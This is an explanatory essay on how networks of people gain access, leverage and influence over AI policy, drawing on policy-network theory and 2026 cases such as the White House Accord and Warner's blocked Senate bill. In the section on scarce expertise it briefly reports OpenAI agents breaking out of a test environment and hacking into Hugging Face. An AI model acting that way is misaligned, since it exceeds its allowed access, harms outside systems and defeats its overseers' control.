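# How networks of individuals gain influence over AI policy: leverage, access and coordination

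## What a policy network is and how it differs from a lobby

A policy network is the pattern of ties among the people and organisations who regularly try to affect government decisions on one subject. A tie is any relationship through which people or organisations pass something useful, such as advice, information, a job, money or trust. Ties connect officials with outsiders, as well as members of each group with one another. Political scientists learned most of what they know about these networks by studying older fields, such as farming, health, energy and the environment, and added AI policy only recently.

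A policy network can be as small as three people, as in this invented example. A university researcher who studies how companies test AI models has coffee with a former student, now an aide to a legislator. A bill before the legislature would make developers report serious incidents. The researcher points out that the draft covers only models already on sale, so developers would not have to tell the regulator about a failure during internal testing. The aide repeats this to a lawyer on the committee handling the bill, and the lawyer rewrites the clause to cover testing. The researcher never meets the lawyer, has no client and asks nobody for a vote. The aide acts as a broker, meaning someone who connects people with no direct tie.

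All of these people belong to a policy subsystem, which Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) define by a topic, a territory and the people actively involved in shaping its affairs. Subsystems nest and overlap, so a local water subsystem sits inside regional and national ones and shares members with the local transport subsystem. The subsystem is roughly the set of people involved, while the network is who talks to, pays, hires or trusts whom, so two subsystems with similar members could have very different networks.

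A lobby is narrower than a policy network. It consists of an organisation, or people it hires, who press officials for an outcome its members or clients already want. Lobbyists belong to policy networks and may be among the best-connected people in them, but these networks also include civil servants, academics and legislative staff. Many of these people have no client, and some disagree about what the law should say.

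### Who gets in, and why officials listen

The classic American picture of these relationships was the "iron triangle" of a congressional committee, an executive agency and the interest group with a stake in the agency's programmes. Each supplies what another needs. The committee passes favourable laws, the agency carries them out and receives a larger budget, and the interest group helps friendly legislators win re-election. A group needs something to trade to get in, and officials listen because they depend on the other two members. The glossary entry *Iron triangles* adds that insiders can expect to be consulted on new laws, rules and appointments affecting their interests, while people speaking for wider interests usually fail to get in.

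Hugh Heclo (1978), in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, called this picture "disastrously incomplete". It rested largely on early studies of agriculture, water and public works. In national policy on abortion, consumer protection or energy, Heclo could not identify anyone in control. Heclo instead saw "issue networks", which were large and loose, with members constantly moving in and out. People joined by following a problem closely, talking about it and trying to do something about it. Knowing the debate in detail helped more than a formal qualification, so a network could include both the regulars at a local planning hearing and a professor whom the White House quietly telephoned. Nobody knew for certain which policy was right, so officials settled for consulting people with a reputation for knowledge.

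Heclo also distinguished networks from lobbies. Members of an issue network share knowledge but do not necessarily agree. They become a coalition if they act together, and may become an ordinary interest organisation if they come to share beliefs, but often they do neither. President Carter's energy plan began among experts close to conservation groups, who had largely bypassed specialists in macroeconomic policy and had to make late amendments. Once Congress took up the plan, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups concerned about jobs joined the argument, and nobody could quickly organise all these knowledgeable people to act together.

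The essay relies on examples and does not count networks systematically. Heclo thought the triangles still existed, but that issue networks overlapped with them and gradually entered them. Social security, for example, became openly controversial after a small circle had managed it quietly for a generation. Heclo also doubted that government by the well informed was good for democracy. Members of issue networks gain standing by finding complications and challenging accepted wisdom, and they have no equivalent of a vote to end an argument. Ordinary citizens hear experts contradict each other and stop believing any of them. In University of Michigan surveys, the share of Americans who thought quite a few of the people running the government did not know what they were doing rose from 28 per cent in 1964 to 52 per cent in 1976. Heclo acknowledged that this rise had many causes.

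British scholars treated the closed and open pictures as two ends of a scale. *Model or Metaphor?* (Dowding 1995) reproduces the best-known version, by David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes. A simplified form follows.

| | Policy community | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Very few members, who consciously exclude some groups | Many members |
| Interests | Mainly economic or professional | The whole range of affected interests |
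| Contact | Frequent, on everything related to the subject | Rises and falls |
| Continuity | Members, values and results persist | Access changes a good deal |
| Agreement | Members share basic values and accept the result | Some agreement, constant conflict |
| Resources | Every member has something to exchange | Some members have little, and officials mostly consult them |
| Power | Balanced enough for all to gain | Unequal, so one member's gain is another's loss |

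On this scheme, officials listen to a policy community because they need what its members hold, and to an issue network mostly to consult it. Dowding objected that these labels describe what happens but don't explain it. When the British government set out to privatise water, the established policy community could not agree on regulation. Environmental groups and the European Community became involved, and ministers, with an election approaching, created a new National Rivers Authority without waiting for consensus. A policy community then formed again around the new arrangements. One can say that the community broke down into an issue network and recovered, but Dowding argued that explaining why requires looking at what each participant wanted and had to bargain with. The objection is fair, and it applies to any account of AI politics that only maps the networks involved.

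### Epistemic communities

The fourth picture concerns experts in particular. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described the "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members come from various disciplines and have four things in common:

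- principles that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would produce which results;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a policy project to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

Membership in an epistemic community depends on professional training, prestige and reputation. Haas argues that officials listen to these experts because they are uncertain about the consequences of a problem, such as a threat to the ozone layer. Officials may not notice the limits of their understanding until a crisis or shock. They then want an explanation of how the process works and what each course of action would lead to, which raw data cannot provide. The experts who give this explanation also shape the decision. They can show who stands to lose, rule out some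 options as unworkable and even change what officials believe is in their own interest. If members of the community take posts inside agencies, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups by what their members share. Members of interest groups and social movements share principles, but not necessarily an account of causes. Members of a profession, such as economists, share methods but no political commitment, although a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, might qualify as an epistemic community. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their account of causes, whereas he expected an interest group to carry on. By this test, the scientists who study whales were an epistemic community in the dispute over whaling, while the whaling industry and the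 environmental lobby were both interest groups.

This standard is demanding, and Haas did not claim that experts usually win. Earlier studies of science policy and regulation in the United States had found that scientists had only slight and passing effects. One contributor to the special issue, G. John Ikenberry, found that agreement among economists shaped the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas's theory concerns the political effect of expert advice and does not assume that the advice is right. Two decades later, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research still dealt narrowly with groups of scientists. Much of it consisted of single case studies, which can show how experts gained influence in one dispute but are a poor guide to how often they do.

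The expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is not an epistemic community in Haas's sense because it lacks a shared project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, and it gives technical feedback without endorsing any particular policy. The AI safety community, whose members work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, comes closer to Haas's definition. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who described the AI safety community as an epistemic community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They found that the community has close-knit ties, a shared jargon and an outsized influence on policy for a relatively small group, and that its members risk all coming to think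 alike.

Paul Sabatier defines an advocacy coalition as a set of people in different positions, such as officials, interest group leaders and researchers, who share basic values and beliefs about a problem and coordinate their actions over time (quoted in the textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions*).

### Access, leverage and influence

People who describe well-connected groups often confuse access, leverage and influence. Access means being heard by someone who makes a decision or advises on it. Leverage is something a network can supply or withhold that decision-makers want or fear. Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the actor.

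In the invented example, the researcher had access to the aide over coffee, and leverage from knowing a fact the aide did not. Whether the researcher also had influence depends on whether the clause would have changed anyway, which the example leaves out. If a company's lawyer had pointed out the same gap to the committee a day earlier, the clause would have changed without the researcher, who would have had no influence however good the briefing was.

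Doctors and other health professionals in Britain, for example, had long dominated policy on the National Health Service. When the Conservative government decided to reorganise the service in the late 1980s, a small team of ministers conducted the review with very little outside advice, as Dowding recounts from research by Gerald Wistow. The health secretary then invited the service to work out the details of implementation, but not to question the framework. The profession was still heard on the details but had lost its influence over the main decision. Such a loss need not be permanent, because ministers depend on professionals to carry out a policy. The same government also overrode the professionals in education, but had retreated somewhat there by 1995.

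Haas observed that some officials consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can point to the advice later if the policy goes wrong. Haas added that even these experts sometimes move the policy in a direction nobody had planned. An invitation to advise is therefore weak evidence for or against experts' influence.

Technical knowledge seems to have been the weakest source of leverage in a dispute over sea defences on the English coast, which Dowding takes from a study by Caroline Cunningham. The local drainage committee and the ministry each had professional experts to support its preferred scheme. The power to grant or refuse money, the legal right to decide and the strength of alliances mattered more.

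### Why individuals have unusual room in AI policy

In a settled policy field, a newcomer with a good argument faces committees, agencies and trade associations that have dealt with one another for decades. AI policy has fewer of these long-established institutions. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, which suggests that many politicians had not yet taken a party position they would have to defend.

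Knowledge is also scarce in government. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which it links to uncompetitive pay. An aide who has to assess a bill without a specialist to consult has good reason to take a call from someone who can explain it. This gives independent researchers an opening, but it gives the companies concerned a larger one, because they employ most of the people who can explain the bill. The same article describes firms with the technical knowledge, legal talent and relationships to shape draft language.

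Authority over AI policy is also divided between the federal government and the states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws and to avoid creating a new AI regulator. BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation* points out that this framework was not binding. An executive order of December 2025 had not itself struck down any state law either. Without comprehensive federal rules, state legislatures had become what Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, calls early experimenters. A person who fails to get a hearing in Washington can try a state capital, so no single group of insiders controls all access to policymakers.

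These conditions resemble the uncertainty from which Haas's theory starts. They make individual influence plausible but do not show that it happened. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) records a discussion that credited the AI safety community with helping to bring about national AI safety institutes and a series of international summits. According to that discussion, officials listened because the community brought tests with measurable results and proposals that fitted into existing regulation. The explanation is sensible, but it is a retrospective judgement, with no comparison to show what governments would have done on their own.

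By late 2026 the subsystem had become crowded. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* lists safety researchers, leading AI companies, legislators, civil society and investors, and calls the field fragmented. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) described a new centre of power forming in Washington around very large companies and their lobbyists. Teachers' unions, AI company employees and opponents of data centres are active too. Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts the participants into six camps, which she calls the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. In an earlier edition of the guide, *AI Factions*, she notes that the AI Safety camp uses "safety" to refer to the risk of extinction, while AI Ethics uses it to refer to bias and discrimination.

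## Finding who decides, when, and through whom they can be reached

Most members of this crowded subsystem decide nothing themselves. Anyone who wants to change a policy has to work out which few people can change it, when they will be open to a proposal, and whom they already listen to. The work takes four steps:

1. Name the decision. "Better AI regulation" is a wish, whereas an institution can adopt or reject a rule that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours.
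2. List the venues, which are the institutions with authority to decide, and the veto points in each, which are the stages at which someone can stop the proposal.
3. List the few people who can move or block the proposal at each stage.
4. Map the ties that reach those people, through advisers, former colleagues, co-authors or donors.

People who begin with the fourth step risk spending months briefing a friendly official who has no say in the decision. Starting there is tempting because they already know who their own contacts are.

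### Venues and veto points

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), and the Senate did not take up the bill.

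Warner had told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. That agreement did not help, because Cruz was in a position to block the bill and disliked its details. He thought it gave too much authority to the board and the department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Meanwhile, he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. For someone who wants incident reporting in federal law, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar are three people to reach, and the likely concession is preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

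A first list for this decision might have looked like this:

| Venue | What it could do | Who could move or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate floor, by unanimous consent | Pass a bill without a recorded vote | Any senator |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Take up, rewrite or ignore a bill | Cruz, as chair |
| House of Representatives | Pass its own bill or the Senate's | Speaker Mike Johnson, who had promised "steady hands" but no legislation |
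| President | Sign or veto a bill, or issue an order to agencies | Donald Trump |
| White House AI task force | Agree voluntary commitments and dates with companies | Jay Clayton, the chair, and three vice chairs |
| State legislatures | Pass their own reporting laws, unless Congress preempts them | Legislative leaders, committee chairs and governors |

The task force has a short list of names: Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all four and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met the companies in December 2026.

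Besides senior people, the list needs to include the people who draft the text and those who advise the person who signs it. In the invented example of the incident-reporting clause, the text was rewritten by a committee lawyer, who would not have appeared in a table like this one.

### The executive or the legislature

Whether to approach ministers or legislators depends partly on the country. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, argued in 2026 that perhaps three or four people matter in the French executive, and that they all know one another. French voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who usually does not sit in parliament. The European Union's AI Act had also already left the French parliament with less to decide. The co-founder would therefore rather brief one cabinet adviser than one ordinary member of parliament. About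 70 per cent of CeSIA's work is private, mainly memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker.

In Britain, by contrast, the prime minister comes from Parliament, party platforms shape policy, and backbenchers can sometimes force ministers to act. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. It hopes that enough informed members will push the government to act or will one day serve in government themselves.

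A mistake also does more damage when there are fewer people to persuade. A campaigner who handles one legislator badly has hundreds more to try, but if they alienate one of four closely connected officials, all four may stop listening to them, and perhaps to other campaigners too. Because these meetings are private, nobody outside them can correct the error or warn the next visitor.

Executive access can also end with an election, because a change of government can remove every useful contact at once. Legislatures move more slowly, but a network with contacts in several parties is less exposed to any one election result. France is due to elect a new president in the spring of 2027. A month before the US midterm elections, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that AI executives had received a warm welcome at the White House but were bracing for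 a Democrat-controlled Congress. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that executive access is fragile and would assign a third of the staff to parliament if CeSIA's staff tripled.

The co-founder runs an organisation that works mainly through the executive, and so has a reason to favour that method. Another person in French AI policy doubts that CeSIA's efforts caused the results for which it claims partial credit. Their disagreement leaves open how much a well-placed briefing achieves, but does not affect the description of who decides in France.

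### A decision made in the White House

The day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page voluntary pact that calls for four layers of checks at companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. It set no penalties or timetable, and said only that turning the steps into law might make sense later.

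Very few people produced the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Speaker Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg then talked with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped to gather support among the guests. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch, according to two of Politico's sources. Six companies signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign.

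This account rests on anonymous sources, three for Semafor and five for Politico, who agree that Zuckerberg played a central part. They cannot establish what the White House would have done without the draft. Trump already favoured a hands-off approach, so some voluntary pledge might have emerged anyway.

The agreement also affected the debate in Congress. Outside the White House, Speaker Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. A network that had worked only on the Senate would have found that people elsewhere had given him an alternative to a bill.

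The Accord left many smaller decisions open. In December the companies agreed with the task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan noted that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. Anyone who wanted to influence what the auditors would examine had only a few weeks to approach six companies and a handful of officials.

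### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon wanted to explain why some subjects suddenly get serious attention from government after years of neglect. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

- In the problem stream, journalists, experts and the public draw attention to something and argue about whether government should deal with it.
- In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue about whether they are workable and affordable.
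- In the politics stream, elections, public mood and the balance of power change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window opens when people recognise a problem, a proposal is ready and the politics allow action. It usually closes soon afterwards. Kingdon called someone who brings these three together a "policy entrepreneur".

Proposals have to be ready beforehand because they take longer to produce than the other two ingredients. An accident can put a problem on front pages in a day, but drafting a rule that lawyers consider workable, estimating its cost and finding out who will object can take months or years. A group that starts drafting after the accident is likely to finish after politicians have moved on. Kingdon drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people develop solutions without waiting for a particular problem and attach them to one when the chance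 comes.

In September 2026, after a run of AI safety failures that Basu called the most alarming yet, Warner and Zuckerberg each had a text ready in response. Zuckerberg's suited the president and needed agreement only from him and the companies that chose to sign. Warner's needed the consent of every senator at a time when the chair of the relevant committee was writing another bill. Having a draft ready was not enough, because the politics stream differed between the White House and the Senate. But the texts also placed different demands on companies, and a compulsory scheme might have failed at the White House too.

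Supporters of a failed proposal can try again when another opportunity comes. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted Congress to return to the subject in the session after the November election, or sooner if an AI catastrophe occurred. The bill's supporters already had a text they could use in either case.

Kingdon's framework is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. An analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood behind a policy change, and can decide that one of them was missing if the policy did not change. Some openings, though, can be found without the framework because their dates are published. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period to work out how government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it also commissioned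 a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. A biosecurity researcher could learn from the announcement which body would write the report, and that the task force's own period would end around mid-February 2027.

### Recording who knows whom

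Once the names are listed, the remaining step is to find out who can reach them. Four kinds of evidence are common, each with its own weakness.

Researchers use surveys and interviews to ask members of a network whom they work with, get information from or consider influential. Christopoulos and Ingold (2015), in *Exceptional or just well connected?*, mapped Swiss climate policy through interviews with 34 organisations, and a dispute in the European Union through a few informants. These methods can reveal private contact, but people forget, boast and withhold information.

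**Joint events.** Guest lists, panels and working groups are often public, but two people on the same list may never have spoken. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists who was at the lunch where the executives agreed the Accord.

**Testimony.** Witness lists and written submissions identify who advised which committee, and on what date. They leave out whoever suggested the witness.

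Employment histories show who has worked in the same office, including people placed in government through fellowships, but not whether former colleagues still talk to each other.

A map drawn only from the lunch's guest list would show Nadella and Bezos as close to the president as Zuckerberg and Huang. It would omit the seating at the earlier dinner, the draft that circulated beforehand and the officials who helped shape that draft.

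Event lists also pose a technical problem. *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks* describes them as "two-mode" networks because they contain two kinds of thing, such as organisations and the events they attend. Analysts often turn them into ordinary networks by drawing a tie between any two organisations at the same event. This discards information about which event connected them and can produce misleading results. A single reception with 40 guests would turn into 780 ties, most of them meaningless. Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould, who studied American health policy in the early 1990s, used a survey question instead of shared events because they thought attending together reflected only short-term goals.

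When authority is divided, it is useful to map the venues where decisions are made as well as the people who make them. In California's Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, many bodies make decisions about water, and a choice by one can create problems for another. An organisation that takes part in two of these bodies can carry information between them, and some collaborative institutions exist to do this. Authority over American AI policy is similarly divided between the federal government and the states, so it helps to know who works in more than one venue.

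Hostility is harder to find in the records. Christopoulos and Ingold thought it highly desirable to include negative relationships, but there are few data on them. A map without them could lead a newcomer to approach an official through a colleague the official dislikes. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a public directory still in a test version, invites people to submit names, organisations and resources, so its coverage depends partly on who contributes. It should be more useful for finding out who works on a subject than for learning whom they trust.

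### Degree, betweenness and structural holes

Network analysts have several ways to describe a person's position. Degree is the number of direct ties the person has. Betweenness measures how often the person lies on the shortest route between two others. To calculate it, take every pair of other people, find what share of their shortest paths runs through the person, and add up the shares:

betweenness of *v* = sum over all pairs *s*, *t* of (shortest paths from *s* to *t* through *v*) ÷ (all shortest paths from *s* to *t*)

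The sociologist Ronald Burt added the idea of a structural hole, a missing tie between two of a person's contacts. Someone whose contacts do not know each other can learn different things from each and choose what to pass on.

Suppose that A, B and C work for the same legislative committee and all know one another. E, F and G work at a research institute and also all know one another. The only link between the two groups is D, who knows C and E. There are nine pairs of a staff member and a researcher, and the only shortest path between each pair runs through D, so D has a betweenness of 9.

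Now suppose that A and F meet at a workshop and stay in touch. D is still on the only shortest path between C and E, which counts as 1. B and E now have two equally short routes, only one of them through D, which counts as one half. The same is true of C and G. Every other pair across the triangles has a shorter route through the link between A and F, so D's betweenness drops from 9 to 2.

| Person | Degree before | Degree after | Betweenness before | Betweenness after |
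|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.5 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Before the workshop, D was the only link between the committee and the institute, but someone who counted only ties would have preferred C or E. After the workshop, D lost most of the advantage of being the only link, despite keeping all the same contacts. Brokers depend on other people not meeting, so some have a reason to discourage introductions.

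Burt's idea leads to a different conclusion about D, who still spans the same structural hole because C and E have no direct tie. One simple version of Burt's "effective size" takes the number of a person's contacts and subtracts the average number of ties each contact has to the person's other contacts. D scores 2 both before and after the workshop. D therefore remains useful to C and E personally, but the two groups can now communicate without D.

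The calculation counts all ties equally. But a committee aide may trust D after ten years of sound advice and ignore an acquaintance from a workshop. If so, D has lost much less than calculated.

### Whether brokers have more influence

Fernandez and Gould tested whether a position like D's is associated with influence. They first distinguished five kinds of broker by the groups that the three people or organisations in a chain belong to. *Two-Mode Brokerage in Policy Networks* sets out the scheme, and the table adds invented examples from AI policy.

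| Role | Groups in the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three belong to the same group | A researcher connects two other researchers |
| Representative | The broker passes information from their own group to an outsider | A researcher tells an aide what colleagues have found |
| Gatekeeper | The broker passes information from an outsider to their own group | An aide chooses which outside research colleagues see |
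| Itinerant broker | The other two belong to one group and the broker to another | An academic connects officials in two agencies |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | A foundation officer introduces an engineer to a legislator |

In their 1994 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Fernandez and Gould found that organisations outside government had more influence when they held any of these positions. Government bodies gained influence only as itinerant brokers and liaisons, where nobody else in the chain belonged to their group. Fernandez and Gould argued that a government body could benefit from connecting others only if they saw it as impartial. Outside organisations could broker while openly taking sides.

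On this evidence, an AI agency that connects companies with independent researchers might lose standing if it started to argue for one side's bill, while an advocacy group that did the same might not. But Fernandez and Gould measured influence by asking other organisations in the network who had it, which captures reputation rather than any change in a decision. Organisations may also seek out those they already consider powerful, so influence could lead to brokerage as well as result from it.

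### Brokers and policy entrepreneurs

Someone who connects two groups may want them to agree, or may want to use both to get a particular result. Christopoulos and Ingold use "policy broker" only for a person or organisation that seeks stability and a workable compromise. They use "policy entrepreneur" for one that promotes a preferred outcome and looks for chances to achieve it. Network analysts often treat the two as the same because both can benefit from structural holes.

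Their European case involved subsidies, the low-cost airline Ryanair and Charleroi airport in Belgium. Two entrepreneurs got the European Commission to back down from a decision to fine one of them, which led to an exception to the EU's ban on state subsidies for private companies. Most major airlines and airports stood to lose and were economically larger, but none was active in the network of 20 people who helped bring about the change. The entrepreneurs had failed when they used prominent politicians as intermediaries, but succeeded when they presented themselves as speaking for a wider group that included regional governments, small airports and other low-cost airlines. Their argument that subsidies helped regions grow came from a contact at Deutsche Bank.

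In the Swiss case, one coalition wanted voluntary measures to cut carbon dioxide emissions, another wanted a tax, and the final policy combined the two. Two private-sector organisations had initiated the voluntary measures, but they had no direct access to the decision, and others saw them as ordinary lobbyists. A centre-right party with influence in parliament and government put forward the feasible solution. The people who write a good proposal may therefore not be the ones who get it adopted.

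Christopoulos and Ingold used a measure of "honest" brokerage to tell brokers from entrepreneurs. The measure rises when a person is the only direct link between others. Brokers scored highly in both cases. Entrepreneurs had many useful contacts but were less often the sole link. Two actors in each case combined the advantages of both roles and apparently switched between them as circumstances changed. In Switzerland, these were a transport representative and an environmental group. Some contacts would have known such actors as brokers and others as entrepreneurs, which made their behaviour hard for opponents to predict.

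By this distinction, Zuckerberg was an entrepreneur for the Accord because he circulated a draft that set out an outcome he wanted. Huang acted partly as a broker by gathering support, but Nvidia also signed and had its own interests. Someone who asks a well-connected person for an introduction should find out which role that person is playing, because an entrepreneur may change the message when passing it on.

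Christopoulos and Ingold chose both cases because the outcomes were surprising, then looked for people who might have caused them. They did not examine similar networks in which policy stayed the same, though some people in those networks must also have held central positions. Their measures also classed one Swiss federal agency as unexceptional, although Christopoulos and Ingold credited it with a decisive effect on the policy.

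## Leverage: what a network can offer or withhold

An official who agrees to a meeting still needs a reason to do what the visitor wants, and often that reason is dependence. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence rises with how much someone wants a thing and falls with how easily they can get it elsewhere. A network therefore has leverage over a decision-maker who needs what its members control and has few other sources for it.

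In the invented example of the incident-reporting clause, the researcher's knowledge would have given little leverage if the aide could have phoned six other specialists. If the researcher was the only one who understood how companies test their models, the aide would have had to listen or risk a faulty bill. Even then, an aide who didn't care much about the bill could have left the fault in.

Officials also control things that networks need. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Although the government needs these companies' engineers to explain what the models can do, the companies can't sell them without its permission. Officials would therefore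 know that a company threatening to stop advising them had a lot to lose.

### Scarce expertise

Expert advice gives a network leverage when officials have found its advice right before, can check at least some of it, and cannot get it from their own staff. Sometimes experts have leverage because they are independent. After OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI had plenty of staff who could examine its systems, but outsiders had little reason to trust their findings. METR still depended on OpenAI for access.

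Experts lose some of this leverage when they share what they know. Once a researcher has told an aide about a gap in a clause, the researcher can no longer withhold that information, and the aide will return only if more questions seem likely. The relationship can end sooner if the researcher makes a serious mistake, if the researcher is suspected of slanting the facts to suit a funder, or if the agency hires its own specialists.

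### Skilled labour and "Pacing the Frontier"

People who build advanced AI can refuse a job, leave one or make demands as a condition of staying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He gives no count, and he has an interest in the story because it supports Anthropic's case for building the technology it warns about. But a company losing good candidates for a known reason would plausibly try to remove that reason.

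The threat to leave is credible when workers are hard to replace, have other offers and act together, but each person can carry it out only once. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". The warning got wide attention, but Coxon no longer had any work to withhold from either company. Automation may weaken the threat for everyone else, because a company that can replace a departing engineer with more computing power has less reason to make concessions. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

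On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

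A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of early signatures from each lab by its staff count on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

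These proportions would be small for a strike, but the signatories were not threatening to stop work if the government did nothing. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording. The signatories' leverage came mainly from their credibility, since they stood to gain from rapid progress but were warning that it might become too rapid.

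The letter's cautious wording made it easier to sign. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought it asked for about as much as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling". He objected that readers could take a phrase such as "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant something far worse. An official who read the letter in the milder sense could accept it and do very little.

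An earlier group of employees had asked for more from their own employers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), six of them anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. The 2026 letter attracted about a hundred times as many signatures, but it had the employers' approval and its request was addressed to someone else. The comparison is loose, because AI had advanced a great deal in two years and the Hugging Face breach had just alarmed the industry.

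Some of what followed the letter had other causes. In September, Fortune (2026) attributed training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among staff. But Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, and the breach came first.

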